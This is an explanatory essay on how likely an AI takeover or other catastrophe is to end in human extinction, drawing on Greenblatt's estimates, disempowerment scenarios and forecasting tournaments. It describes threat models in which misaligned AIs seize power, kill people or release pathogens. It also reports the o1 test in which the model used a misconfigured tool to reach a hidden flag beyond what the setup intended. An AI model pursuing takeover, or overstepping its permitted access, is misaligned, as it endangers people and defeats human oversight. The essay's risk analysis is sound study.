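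Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that it would be misleading to announce near-certain death if that was not the likely outcome. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone and said his post was only about what an indifferent AI would do. The book's supplement compares the book's title to a shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* grants that it is not completely certain that AI kills everyone, but still says this is overwhelmingly more likely.

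### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people then living die in expectation, and that extinction is about 25% likely. These figures are his personal judgements, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

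His definitions matter when comparing his figures with others. He does not count it as a takeover if AIs gain power mainly through bargains with people that the AIs then keep. By extinction he means that every human dies within 300 years as a result of the takeover. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent. If an AI copies people's minds into a computer, he counts them as dead only if they would object on reflection.

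Greenblatt considers three causes of death, beginning with industrial expansion. He thinks AIs are about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people themselves, or someone else might reward them for it, such as aliens they expect to meet. He includes *acausal trade*, a speculative form of cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20%, so the chance that AIs have such a motive and it is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

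A small motive could fail because the AI was too impatient to wait a month, or was in a race with others that it had to win. The AI might also never get around to acting on it. People and organisations rarely carry out a very minor aim unrelated to the rest of their work, even one that takes very few resources. After allowing for stronger concern and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

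| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| Motives to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

He uses "motives to kill" to mean that an AI might want something specific done to people, perhaps because people featured so heavily in its training. He thinks this unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. The takeover itself could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, but any AI might want to keep human allies for a time. He also counts deaths from other AIs' failed takeover attempts along the way, some of which might use a pandemic.

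The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%. Greenblatt gives about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. This figure is an average over futures in which everyone dies, futures in which nearly everyone lives, and many in between, so it is not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

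The result depends most on the 85% chance assigned to a small motive. One reader of the notes shared the general reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. With that figure, Greenblatt's method gives only an 8 to 12% chance that a small motive exists and works, and expansion would probably kill nearly everyone.

Greenblatt has also changed his numbers. In a comment under Soares's post, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it would kill literally everyone at two-thirds of that, or about 33%. He later edited the comment to say that 20% was a better figure for the first, so his figure for extinction must have been lower still. Shifts of this size are normal when someone has no data. They suggest that his estimate is precise enough to rule out confidence that everyone would die or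 that some would survive, but not to distinguish a 15% chance of extinction from a 35% one.

### Survival without recovery

People could live through an AI takeover and still never recover. They would have only what the AI allowed them and could not build an industrial civilisation without its consent.

The ways of keeping people alive that take the fewest resources would also leave them the least. According to Greenblatt, preserving the Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while it boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. An AI with only a very slight motive to save people might therefore do so without preserving any farmland, wildlife or open sky.

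*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents a more comfortable version as the likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course. People would live well on a tiny share of the universe but never get more. The essay points out that people let species die out mainly when saving them takes substantial resources, and that farm animals suffer because people profit from them. A mature superintelligence could save humanity with a tiny fraction of its resources and would have no use for human labour, so it would have little reason to let people die or mistreat them. The argument requires the superintelligence to care about people slightly, perhaps as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that took no effort to protect.

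Readers of the essay questioned how stable this arrangement would be. The AI might let people die out if they became slightly less valuable to it than another use of the same resources, or give them a real share of power if they became slightly more valuable. One reader cited humanity's treatment of Indigenous peoples and of other species, and asked why an AI trained on human data would do better. The essay places most of the remaining danger of extinction in the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, when sparing people might still take substantial resources or be risky.

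How bad permanent confinement would be depends partly on one's values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that shutting humanity in a "terrarium" while an AI took everything else would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy. Others might be content with a long and comfortable life on a small part of the Earth.

### Deaths that nobody intends

Soares and Christiano mainly disagree about what an AI would want. Such wants play little part in Critch and Tsimerman's story about robots that put solar panels on farmland. Many people regard the robots as friends, and the robots promise to give their earnings to charity. When food becomes scarce, people argue that humanity deserves to survive, but they no longer have enough votes or money for the argument to matter. Some turn to violence, and the robots kill them as pests.

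Many members of such a society could care slightly about humans and still fail to act on it. Each landowner gains by replacing crops with solar panels, and one who kept growing food out of kindness would fall behind the others. Christiano sees the same problem in a race between AIs. A government strong enough to protect farmland could solve it, but in this scenario machines also cast most of the votes.

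Critch and Tsimerman define unintended killing narrowly. They class a disaster as intentional if anyone meant to kill even some people and the deaths then spread to almost everyone, much as a murderer who kills the wrong person is still a murderer. Their definition is harder to apply to a superintelligence that knew its factories would kill everyone and built them anyway. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which would involve no killing.

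Their intentional stories also include dangers that need not fade as people die. In the story about states, governments program rigid limits into fleets of drones, so that each violation sets off an automatic response that crosses another limit. The machines keep fighting for countries whose people are dying out. An ordinary war weakens as armies run out of soldiers and factories run out of workers, but a war between machines might not. In the story about companies, a firm develops a vaccine for its employees and then releases deadly germs, hoping to protect its employees while it bargains for their safety. If the vaccine worked, the employees might be among the few survivors and also control the robots.

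### What would make an agent stop

An agent might stop doing harm once it had everything it wanted. An AI that cared only about getting a high score from whoever graded its work might be satisfied when it got one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving such AIs what they want while doing so takes few resources, but does not expect this to work indefinitely. An AI much more powerful than people could decide that the safest way to keep its score high forever was to leave nobody able to lower it.

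Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would stay satisfied. They argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that an agent with many preferences remains unsatisfied as long as any one of them is unmet. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build an energetic one to save itself work, and that companies would keep developing more ambitious AIs because those AIs earn more. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* points out that even a satisfied AI could be dangerous, because it might not bother to avoid killing people even if it could reach its goals without killing them.

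Yudkowsky cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model as evidence that training makes AIs persistent. The model was supposed to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, but the program failed to start. The model found a badly configured tool on the machine running the test, used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to reveal the text, and then read the text. Nobody had planned for that solution. But OpenAI's account ends when the model has the text, so the episode is better evidence that an AI will try hard than that it will never have enough.

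An AI that still depended on human labour would have to spare at least the people it needed, though only until it could replace them. Deals might protect people for longer. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill recommended training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI might prefer a modest, certain reward to a gamble on taking over the world. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs would also be more willing to make deals, because they would value a distant victory less. But once an AI no longer needed anything from people, it would keep its promises only if it valued keeping them or expected someone else to punish it for breaking them.

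An AI that cared about people would avoid that difficulty, but its concern would have to last. An AI that rebuilt itself many times could lose a minor value, and if it let others expand freely, they might not share that value. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that AIs competent enough to prevent such changes in their civilisation would also preserve their concern for people.

An AI that attacked humanity could also lose. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven, partly because they have not settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. People might shut it down after an early attack, or a rival AI might stop it. The survivors could then be in much the same position as after a disaster that no intelligent agent directed, and in control of the land again.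 But if the AI had already released a pathogen or a long-lived greenhouse gas, defeating it would not end that danger.

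## What forecasters say about the step from catastrophe to extinction

Greenblatt's 25% is an estimate of a single step: if AIs took over, how likely is it that nobody would be left? Forecasters seldom estimate such a step directly. More often they give one probability for a great catastrophe and another for extinction, and dividing the second by the first gives a rough measure of how self-limiting they think the cause is:

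ratio = P(extinction from a cause) / P(great catastrophe from the same cause)

If a forecaster gives a plague a 5% chance of killing at least a billion people and a 0.05% chance of killing everyone, the ratio of the second to the first is 1%, so they expect 99 out of 100 plagues that deadly to leave survivors. This ratio corresponds to e in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

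The division works only if every extinction also counts as a catastrophe. If a forecaster defines a catastrophe as 10% of people dying within five years, an AI that killed 1% of people a year could kill nearly everyone without causing one. Deadlines have the opposite effect and make the ratio too low. A catastrophe in 2095 might not lead to extinction until 2110, so a forecast that ends in 2100 would count the catastrophe but not the extinction.

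Published figures are usually group medians, and dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe may not match any forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 20%, and extinction at 1%, 0.1% and 4%. Their own ratios are 50%, 1% and 20%. The medians are 10% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, which give a ratio of 10% that none of the three holds.

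### The Oxford survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal survey at a conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. The figures are participants' median best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of a billion deaths, then about 15% of humanity.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
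|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was much more likely than AI to kill a million people, but a hundred times less likely to kill everyone. Their median probability for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction.

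The ratio was not always low for catastrophes that nobody intended. The survey also asked about molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds things atom by atom. The ratio was 50% both for weapons made with it and for an accident. Perhaps the participants were thinking of machines that copy themselves, which could spread everywhere without anyone wanting them to.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They did not say how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are also likely to worry about it more than most. The survey is best read as a record of what one small group believed in 2008, long before anything like today's AI existed.

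### An estimate built from assumptions

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used the survey's 2% figure for engineered pandemics as one of three estimates of the risk of extinction from biological weapons. They thought that figure was subjective and unreliable, so they built the other two estimates from separate steps.

One of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates concerns research on germs that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002 to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such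 pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

The other estimate extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In the data on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, the chance that an attack kills at least D people is roughly D^(−0.5), so about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill at least 5 billion. The exponent for wars is −0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill that many. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one biological attack a year and one new war every two years, and that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of the very worst wars. They also assumed that a tenth of events with more than 5 billion deaths would end in extinction.

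| Route | Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Assumed step to extinction | Extinction per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on dangerous germs | 0.016–0.8% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Biological terrorism | 0.0014% | 1 in 10 | 0.014% |
| Biological warfare | 0.0005% | 1 in 10 | 0.005% |

All three results are more than a hundred times lower than the survey's 2%. But the calculations assume a probability for the step to extinction, so the results are not independent evidence that biological catastrophes leave survivors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary and very conservative. A smaller figure for laboratory pandemics is reasonable, since most of them would kill far fewer than 5 billion people, but the data don't show how much smaller it should be. The 1 in 10 for events that kill two-thirds of humanity looks high compared with Rodriguez's judgements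 of 1 to 10% even after a war that kills 90% of people and darkens the sky.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, because the figures are based on the past and cheaper biotechnology could put dangerous weapons within reach of many more people.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The participants were 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-term questions about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for good explanations.

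FRI and Rose Hadshar's post on the AI forecasts defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 alive. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.1 at the threshold for catastrophe and more than 14 at the threshold for extinction. The AI figures below come from that post, the nuclear ones from FRI's post on nuclear risk, and the disease ones from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* All are medians for the period up to 2100. "Experts" means specialists in the risk concerned. There were about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only 7 for disease.

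| Cause | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |
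| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

Both groups gave natural disease the lowest ratio, as the Oxford participants had. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

The AI experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', mostly because the experts think a catastrophe is more likely. The two groups differ by a factor of 5.6 on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but by only 1.4 on the chance that one would lead to extinction. For engineered disease, the experts' figure for extinction is a hundred times higher, and most of that gap comes from the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, on which the groups differ by a factor of 27. This result rests on seven people, so it may be weak evidence of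 what biologists in general believe.

For nuclear weapons, the groups' estimates differ by a factor of 2 for catastrophe and about 7 for extinction. FRI suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to cause a global disaster, while others doubted that even a global war would. A few distrusted the research because many of the researchers have campaigned for arms control, though one team pointed out that alarming results might equally have led them to campaign.

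Superforecasters also gave natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes a ratio of nearly 9%, higher than their ratio for nuclear weapons or engineered disease. They put the chance of a natural catastrophe at only 0.05%. Perhaps they reasoned that an impact big enough to kill a tenth of humanity might well kill nearly all of it.

The superforecasters' ratio for AI rises from 1% for 2030 to 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100. They may have believed that later systems would be more capable of killing any survivors. But their ratio for nuclear weapons also rises, from 0.2% to 1.9%, although they expected only slightly more warheads by 2040 than there are now. Both ratios may rise partly because later dates give survivors more time to die out.

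### Why participants thought extinction so hard

The most common argument against extinction by AI was that finding and killing everyone would be difficult. One team pointed out that 2 million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about 10,000, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team expected the armed forces of several countries to attack while the AI was still trying to gain control of mines, robots and chip factories. On nuclear war, participants noted that most targets are in the northern hemisphere and that nobody would aim a missile at the Arctic tundra or a small Pacific island.

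These reasons are weaker against displacement, which some participants also thought possible. One team wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible biological weapon. Under the tournament's definition, this would count as survival only if the tribe had at least 5,000 members.

The argument about logistics concerns extinction, so it gives little reason to lower estimates of the chance that AI takes permanent control while leaving some people alive. The tournament included no question about that outcome.

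### What debate changed

FRI had hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

The forecasts for disease did change, though not because the groups had debated them. FRI kept catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the main tournament because it feared participants would describe dangerous methods, and asked about them only in surveys before and after. Both groups' median forecasts for extinction from natural disease fell about tenfold between the surveys, while their forecasts for catastrophe stayed about the same. The superforecasters' forecast for extinction from engineered disease also fell about tenfold, while the experts'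 rose slightly. Half of the 14 biological experts did not answer the second survey, so some of the change in that group's forecasts may be due to who dropped out.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk ranged from 5% to 1 in 15 million, depending on the wording and the examples they gave. Forecasters have more practice, but some of their estimates are as low as 1 in 50,000, and an error in one of those changes the ratio between extinction risk and catastrophe risk by the same factor.

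FRI tried to identify the more reliable forecasters by asking everyone to predict what the others would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did best, the medians for AI were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of 5%. For the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, the ratio was 8%. Each ratio is about a third of that for the whole group. However, people who predict others' opinions well don't necessarily predict events well, and FRI notes that superforecasters may have had an advantage because many of them know one another.

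After the tournament, participants also estimated the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts gave 6% and 7%. Without that condition, the superforecasters' figure for 2100 was 0.225%, so many of them gave low figures partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive by 2070.

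### Later forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low figures for AI, but it is mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that people's accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. The results so far therefore give no reason to prefer a ratio of 5% to one of 25%.

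A newer study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters how large language models, the AI behind chatbots, might affect biological risk. The median specialist gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if the models gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. An epidemic of that size would kill about one in 80,000 people worldwide, so the fivefold increase in its likelihood can't be applied to the risk of extinction.

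### What people meant in September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans".

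News reports often group such warnings under the label "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios reports that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade | Extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Extinction, as Axios reports it |
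| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Not specified |
| Paul Christiano | None given | Permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die" |

Only the first two rows are about everyone dying. Christiano was describing what he expects if companies build superintelligence without better ways to align it, and his wording allows for survivors. Hinton has called all such numbers wild guesses.

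Surveys can blur the same distinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome". Someone who expected humanity to survive under permanent AI rule could have given the same answer. Even specialists sometimes report a forecast of collapse as one of extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the astronomer Martin Rees gives humanity a 50% chance of going extinct, but his well-known estimate was that present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century.

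None of the people in the table gave separate figures for a catastrophe and for extinction, so their ratios are unknown. Hubinger's must be above 10%, because it would be above 10% even if he thought a catastrophe was certain. His estimate for a single decade is more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the period to 2100. The experts finished their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
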